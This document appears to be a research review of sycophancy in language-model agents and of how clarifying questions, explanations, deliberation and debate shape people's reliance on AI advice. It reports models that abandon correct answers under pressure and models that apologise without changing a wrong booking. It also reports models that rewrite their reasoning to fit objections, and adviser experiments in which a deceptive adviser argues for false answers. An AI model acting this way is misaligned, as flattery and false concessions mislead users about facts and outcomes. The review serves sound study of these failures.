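An agent gives way to pressure if it drops accurate figures about delays because the user sounds annoyed. It makes the opposite mistake if it insists on the delays after the user has shown that the figures are for another line. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls this second mistake stubbornness and measures it alongside sycophancy. An agent can also reply "You're right, I'm sorry" but leave the 06:10 booking unchanged, so that the user thinks the matter is settled until the ticket arrives.

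Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that some models often concede without changing their answer. After each answer to an exam question, the models received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When OLMo-2 7B, an open model, had answered correctly, about 80% of its replies to this message opened with a concession but kept the correct answer. Qwen3 models almost never did this.

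Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, report that newer models rarely apologize. When they give way, they change or discard their earlier reasoning to fit the objection. A user may find this harder to notice than an apology, and the new reasons may be no more faithful than the old ones.

### Rebuttals with and without reasons

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. In the FlipFlop experiment the same year, Philippe Laban and colleagues disagreed with models without giving a reason. Kim and Khashabi report that this always lowered overall accuracy.

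Kim and Khashabi varied the rebuttal in tests of eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on multiple-choice questions. When two models disagreed, one model's answer could serve as the user's objection to the other's. If the original answer was wrong, the rebuttal was always right. For comparison, they showed the model both answers side by side and asked it to judge between them.

| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
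|---|---|---|
| Formal request to assess the other answer, without reasons | 16% | 32% |
| The same request with the full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |

Adding the reasoning to a formal rebuttal doubled the corrections but nearly tripled the losses. In 319 of these exchanges graded by another model, the successful rebuttals were on average slightly better argued than the original answers, and the unsuccessful ones were worse. But the most persuasive challenge was a flat assertion with no reasons.

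When a model gives way this easily, a changed answer is also weak evidence that the new answer is right. If half of the first answers are wrong, only 55% of the changes after "The answer should be C" are corrections, compared with 64% when the two answers are presented side by side. Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest that users who want to correct a model start a new session and ask it to evaluate both answers.

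Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found in *SycEval* that simple rebuttals produced the most corrections, while rebuttals with citations produced the most new errors. An agent with web access should open the cited source before giving it any weight.

### Whether "Are you sure?" improves answers

Lee found that a bare challenge can improve a model's answers if the model can reason at length. When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Tests that cut replies short therefore miss much of the benefit.

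The effect also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, d the share of right answers the model drops, and f the share of wrong answers it fixes. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ad,

which is positive only if a < f/(f + d). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is about 76%, and it had been right 66% of the time. A model with the same habits that was right 95% of the time would lose almost 11 points. Asking a good agent "Are you sure?" after every answer may therefore do harm, unless the agent very rarely drops a right answer.

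Other studies found less benefit. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, pushback would help such models only if their first answers were right less than about a quarter of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones, probably because a model can redo a calculation but cannot use reasoning to recover a fact it never learned. An agent that can look up the punctuality figures has an advantage here.

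Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. They compared each conversation with the same conversation without the user's objection, because models sometimes change their answers without being challenged. On arithmetic problems, two of Anthropic's models reacted in opposite ways, which a count of changed answers would not show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected and in 70% to 91% under most polite objections, and at least 85% of those recalculated replies ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating, and when the user stated the opposite view, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

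The same study used 240 short moral stories, assuming that none had a correct verdict. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Other models reacted more to doubt. A model's score on one kind of challenge is therefore almost no help in predicting its response to the other.

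Models also moved about 40 points more on stories where their own verdicts had been close to evenly split. This is the right direction, since evidence that lowers an agent's confidence from 90% to 75% would lower it from 50% to 25%. But Claude Sonnet 5 was 17.5 points more likely to change its verdict even on stories where all 21 of its earlier verdicts had agreed.

### Who makes the claim

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how models respond to the same false claim from different sources, using questions the models otherwise answered correctly. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Apparently credible sources, such as experts and lookup tools, misled them far more often than users did, and a source's influence grew with its stated accuracy. This is broadly what the standard requires, because a source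 that is usually right deserves more weight, even when it is wrong.

However, a source described as reliable may not be. Kumar (2026) found in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that a single note from a "verified source" led seven of eight models to abandon 45% to 88% of their right answers. A model could therefore trust a travel website that calls its own timetable verified over a user who takes the train every day.

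The number of objectors matters too. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four open models the answers of six simulated colleagues. The models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the colleagues were divided and 63% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected only from 33% to 52%. Deferring to six people can be reasonable, because six independent objections, each three times as likely if the agent is wrong as if it is right, would multiply the odds that it is wrong by 3⁶ = 729. But objections from six copies of the same model that share the same mistake should count for little more than one.

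### Why models give way

The usual explanation for why models give way to pressure is that they are trained on human approval. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a model to produce the kind people prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic response to an accurate one, so this training can reward agreement.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Each model took three tests of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the version from just before preference training already scored at least 92% as high as the version from just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Much of the sycophancy was already present after the preceding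 stage, in which models learn from example conversations.

This makes preference training less likely to be the main cause, at least in small models, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Many of the example conversations were written by frontier models that had already gone through preference training and could have passed on habits learned from it.

Shapira and colleagues tested for approval-seeking in another way, by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false belief about equally often in both cases. The researchers conclude that sycophancy is part of a broad and usually useful tendency to take up information from the conversation, and that models give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims. The result is good evidence that models give way even when they are told the user won't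 see the answer. It doesn't show how they acquired the habit, because a habit learned through approval could persist without it.

### Remedies and their cost in stubbornness

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this instruction made GPT-4.1 biased against the user in disputes where the user was one of the parties. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect.

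Training works better but can make models stubborn. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that extra training on artificial examples made models repeat users' opinions less often. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured the stubbornness. After a model answered wrongly, a simulated user suggested the right answer, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65% to 80%.

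Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B then abandoned its right answers less often, by 33 points, but it also corrected its mistakes less often when given real evidence, by about 50 points. Training it both to keep right answers and to correct mistakes improved both on three of four sets of questions. The same training improved both on only one of the four sets for Qwen3-8B, which had seldom given way before training.

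Changing a model's internal activity directly has a similar drawback. Lee found a setting that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers but also cut its corrections from 14% to under 2%. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, which may exaggerate the trade-off.

A low rate of giving way is therefore not enough to show that a model has good judgment. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from more credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 resists pressure much better, but it also rejects many suggestions it should accept.

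It is unclear how far training can separate giving way to arguments from giving way to pressure. Shapira and colleagues found that disabling the few internal connections that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections. Kumar could suppress deference to "verified" sources and deference to users largely independently, which suggests that models don't use a single mechanism for all deference. But both kinds of deference depend on who is speaking, and an agent needs to distinguish evidence from bare assertions.

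Keeping an agent's working in the conversation may also help it hold on to correct answers. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct answer as if it were the model's own earlier reply. Objections raised the rate at which it abandoned the answer by 4 to 6 percentage points when the reply included the full calculation, and by 17 to 32 points when it didn't. A faulty calculation also protected a wrong answer, though less completely, so the calculation has to be open to challenge too.

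### Developers' rules on disagreement

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. The facts it gives should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and it may politely push back on requests that conflict with the user's best interests. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to give honest opinions even when people would rather hear something else, and to examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones.

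The constitution also asks Claude to point out when a plan seems mistaken but to respect the user's decision. An agent can therefore give way on a decision without changing its view of the facts. It might say, "I'll book the 07:40, though it has been late one morning in three."

Claude's constitution requires it to stay firm on a few absolute limits, such as never helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, even when an argument for crossing them seems compelling. This can be consistent with the rule that an agent should respond to evidence. If the people who argue for crossing such a limit are mostly trying to manipulate the model, a clever argument is evidence of manipulation.

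### When the user is the authority

An unexplained objection is strong evidence when it concerns the user's own preferences. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user likes to arrive early, and the user says, "No, I don't." If people are 100 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds that the user likes to arrive early fall from 9:1 to 9:100. The agent's confidence falls to about 8%, which is low enough to drop the assumption. A test that counted every change of mind after an unexplained objection as sycophancy would penalize the agent for correctly dropping it.

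Some objections could be about either preferences or facts. "I don't want the 06:10" could mean that the user would rather sleep, or that the user thinks the 07:40 is punctual. In the second case, the agent should give the punctuality figures once, so that the user doesn't decide on a false premise, and then book whichever train the user chooses.

People can be wrong about their own preferences, especially future ones. A user who says in the evening that getting up at five will be no trouble may have canceled their last three early trains. That record is evidence too, and the agent can mention it. But users have a right to decide about their own mornings even if they predict them badly, so if the user still wants the 06:10 train, the agent should book it.

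## What these exchanges do to people's judgement

Talking with an agent can make a user feel understood, trust the agent, follow its advice or judge that advice more accurately. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a user has a meeting at ten. The agent asks whether they want a quiet seat, they say yes, and it books one on a train that arrives at 10:20. The user may feel understood because the agent did what they asked, yet trust it no more than before. If they keep the booking, they are relying on the agent but have misjudged its answer, because the train arrives after the meeting starts.

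Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and that user approval alone is a poor measure of success. For instance, the user study of DR-Arg could not have detected excessive reliance because its robot was always right.

The rate at which people accept an agent's answers is a poor measure of their judgement unless researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose an agent proposes one of two trains for each of ten trips and is right six times. One user accepts the six right proposals and rejects the four wrong ones, and so takes the right train every time. Another user also accepts six proposals, but three of them are wrong, so this user takes the right train only four times. Researchers call accepting wrong answers over-reliance and rejecting right ones under-reliance. A design that raises acceptance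 of right and wrong answers equally makes people more compliant but does not improve their judgement.

### Clarifying questions and checking

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how an assistant's clarifying questions affect the way people check its answer. Each of 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and one open preference. The lock, for example, had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose to fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. Half of the participants received a recommendation at once. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts.

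Each participant saw three recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For participants who answered the assistant's questions, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other in a part it hadn't. Every recommendation followed the participant's stated preferences. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a suitable kit whose mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch every mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements beside the chat.

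| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

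All of these differences were statistically significant. Overall, acceptance rose from 46% to 60%. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, but 81% of the people who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more.

People who had answered questions accepted correct recommendations 15 percentage points more often than people who had not, and faulty ones 13 points more often. The two groups were about equally good at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones, as the gap between the acceptance rates for each was 22 points without questions and 24 with them.

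People whose assistant asked questions accepted more faulty recommendations, and almost all of the increase came from mistakes in the parts it had asked about. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts, but only 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere, which is close to the 39% in the group without questions. When they could write to the assistant to ask for changes, they named 23% of the mistakes in the parts it had asked about and 37% of the others. In 24% of the cases where participants in either group later said they had noticed the mistake, they had still left the faulty paragraph unchanged.

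Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which uses Clark and Brennan's idea of grounding. When people answer a question and then see their answer reflected in the recommendation, they have evidence that the assistant understood them, and they may treat that whole part of the decision as settled. But this is evidence only about the preference, not about when the bracket will arrive.

The other explanation is that the recommendations suited people better. For the group without questions, the researchers picked the open preferences at random, so many paragraphs went against what the reader would have chosen. People who had answered questions asked for changes based on taste less often (11% of cases, compared with 19%). Some of the extra acceptance was therefore deserved, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

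The test also made mistakes far more common than they would be with a good assistant, and nobody had to use the lock they chose. In other ways, the test may have been easier than real life. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an unmet requirement, but only one found a claim that contradicted the assistant's sources.

The rule for asking counted only the trouble of answering, but these results mean it should also count the mistakes a question makes users more likely to miss. If one booking in ten contains some other mistake that wastes 30 minutes, and a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to let it through, the question wastes another 0.1 × 0.13 × 30 ≈ 0.4 minutes on average. That is a small loss for a train ticket, but it grows with the size of the mistakes the user might miss.

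### Discussing a decision with an AI

A clarifying question only collects information from the user, but a discussion can also show where the user and the AI disagree, which might make the user more careful. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked 153 people to predict whether a university would admit each of four applicants. One group decided alone. Another gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and how much each part of the application had counted toward it, and then answered again.

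The third group discussed each application with the AI. Participants first stated how much each item, such as the applicant's grades, should raise or lower the chance of admission. The AI then showed its own figures, pointed out where they differed from the participants' figures, and invited participants to defend theirs or question the AI's.

The AI could also change its view. Let a be the AI's figure for an item and h the person's. Let s be the strength of the person's argument, which a language model graded from 0 to 1, and u the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1. The AI's new figure was

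((1 − u)a + sh) / (1 − u + s).

If the AI thinks the grades add 13 points and the person thinks they subtract 5, then with u = 0.2 and s = 0.8 the AI moves to +4. An argument with a strength of 0 does not move it. This is a reasonable defense against mere pressure if the language model can tell a strong argument from a well-phrased one.

| | Explanation only | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
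| Wrong recommendations followed | 65% | 47% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Only the difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. People who decided alone did not differ significantly in accuracy from either of the other two groups. Those who saw only an explanation felt more confident than those who decided alone, although they were, if anything, less accurate. In the discussion group, 15 of the 48 participants noticed that the AI favored American applicants over Asian ones, a bias it had learned from its data.

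The researchers deliberately picked hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time, so ignoring it would not make people less accurate. If people kept following wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones at the rates in the table, discussion would lose its advantage once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. Participants who discussed decisions with the AI also spent seven times as long on each one, so the extra thinking time may have helped them as much as the discussion did.

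People seem to benefit less when the conversation only explains the AI's view. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications with an AI that was correct on 70% of them. Participants answered first, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. One group got no explanations. The others could explore the same kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that referred back to the factors they had themselves relied on, or an unscripted conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4.

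| Explanations | Correct decisions | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about their own factors | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. A single measure would have misled the researchers, as the last two columns show. Explanations tended to make people follow the AI more when it was right, but they also made people abandon more of their own right answers. This second effect was strongest with the GPT-4 assistant, which held the most natural conversation. Its users also had the poorest grasp of which factors most influenced the AI.

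He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Fluent answers to every question could well produce this illusion. The admissions AI, by contrast, asked people to justify their own figures and showed them where the two sides disagreed. This may be why over-reliance fell with the admissions AI and rose with the other, but the tasks and the accuracy of the two AIs also differed.

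### Questioning one adviser or hearing two

A user who doubts an answer can question the agent, but this exposes a mistake only if the user asks about the right thing and the agent doesn't explain the mistake away. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with people playing the part of future AI advisers. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The advisers, mostly student debaters, had the full text and could quote short passages from it. In some sessions, a judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In others, two advisers defended opposite answers.

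Judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two. A single adviser who argued for the wrong answer deceived them in 40% of sessions. The most common reason for judges' errors with one adviser, accounting for 52% of them, was failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opposing adviser would have had good reason to quote that evidence.

With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges chose the right answer about equally often with one adviser (80%) and with two (78%). They did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because they noticed its clumsy falsehoods. A later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), is less reassuring. Its 68 participants judged claims about COVID-19 after questioning one or two advisers running on GPT-4o. Half held mainstream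 views about the disease and half were skeptical.

With two opposed advisers, people's accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser, who was right about half the time, it went from 61% to 60%. Splitting the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right shows two large effects that largely cancel out.

| Single adviser | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
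| Argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when an adviser argued against it, and their questions didn't protect them. Two advisers arguing opposite sides helped people with mainstream views most, leaving them 15 points more accurate than a single adviser did. For skeptics the advantage was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

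An adviser that is wrong half the time is a worst case, however. If people reacted the same way to one that was right 90% of the time, they would be 79% accurate, better than the 70% they reached with two opposed advisers. By this calculation, a single adviser is better if it is right more than about 70% of the time. But when it was wrong, which is when users most need to question it, they would still be right only 37% of the time.

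Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger persuader, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about. Across five experiments with 507 participants, they arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate between two advisers, but went from 51% to 49% after a session with one adviser. The researchers compared each group with its own starting point, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The difference in final accuracy, about nine points, is therefore a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage.

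Combining several people's judgments helped further. When the researchers pooled votes after the debate and weighted them by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy (63% before and 62% after). Using another AI as the judge was less dependable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

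### Designs meant to keep people alert

Someone who favors dialogue could reply that these failures come from careless design, and that a good interface would keep people thinking, for instance by showing evidence on both sides or asking for the user's own view first.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the first idea in conditions closer to everyday use than a staged debate. Their 192 participants knew that the AI, a version of GPT-4, was usually right, and it answered 75% of these questions correctly. Everyone could chat with it freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading them gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

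One possible reason is that a good argument for the wrong answer also leads some people away from a right one. If an AI is right three times in four, a 3-point loss when it is right would cancel a 9-point gain when it is wrong. Showing both sides is therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong or where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Looking up the AI's answers did not reliably help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly, possibly because people ask more about questions they find hard.

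Some evidence supports asking people for their own view first. According to He and colleagues, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that interfaces that make people think about the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, though Zheng and colleagues add that people tend to rate such interfaces less favorably. But answering first is not enough by itself, since everyone in the loan experiment did so and those who chatted with GPT-4 still abandoned most of their right answers when the AI was wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, both groups with an AI answered first, so this step cannot explain why discussion did better than explanation.

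The scripted chat that referred back to people's own factors was meant to make them compare their reasons with the AI's, but it too brought no significant improvement in reliance over the ordinary scripted chat. Showing sources looks more promising. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which sources helped people reject wrong answers but also made them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

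Zheng and colleagues propose some remedies for the effect they found but have not yet tested them. An assistant could display which requirements it has checked and which it has only assumed. For the train with the quiet seat, it might write, "Quiet seat: as you asked. Arrival before ten: not checked." It could also check its work more thoroughly in the parts it has asked about, where users are least likely to catch a mistake, or ask users to compare the final plan with their requirements. Labelling a whole topic "covered" could make the effect worse by giving users another reason not to check it.

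Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question how easily people can find and correct mistakes in systems built on argument graphs. Extra care can also make a system less pleasant to use. The people who discussed university applicants with the AI were less satisfied than those who decided alone.
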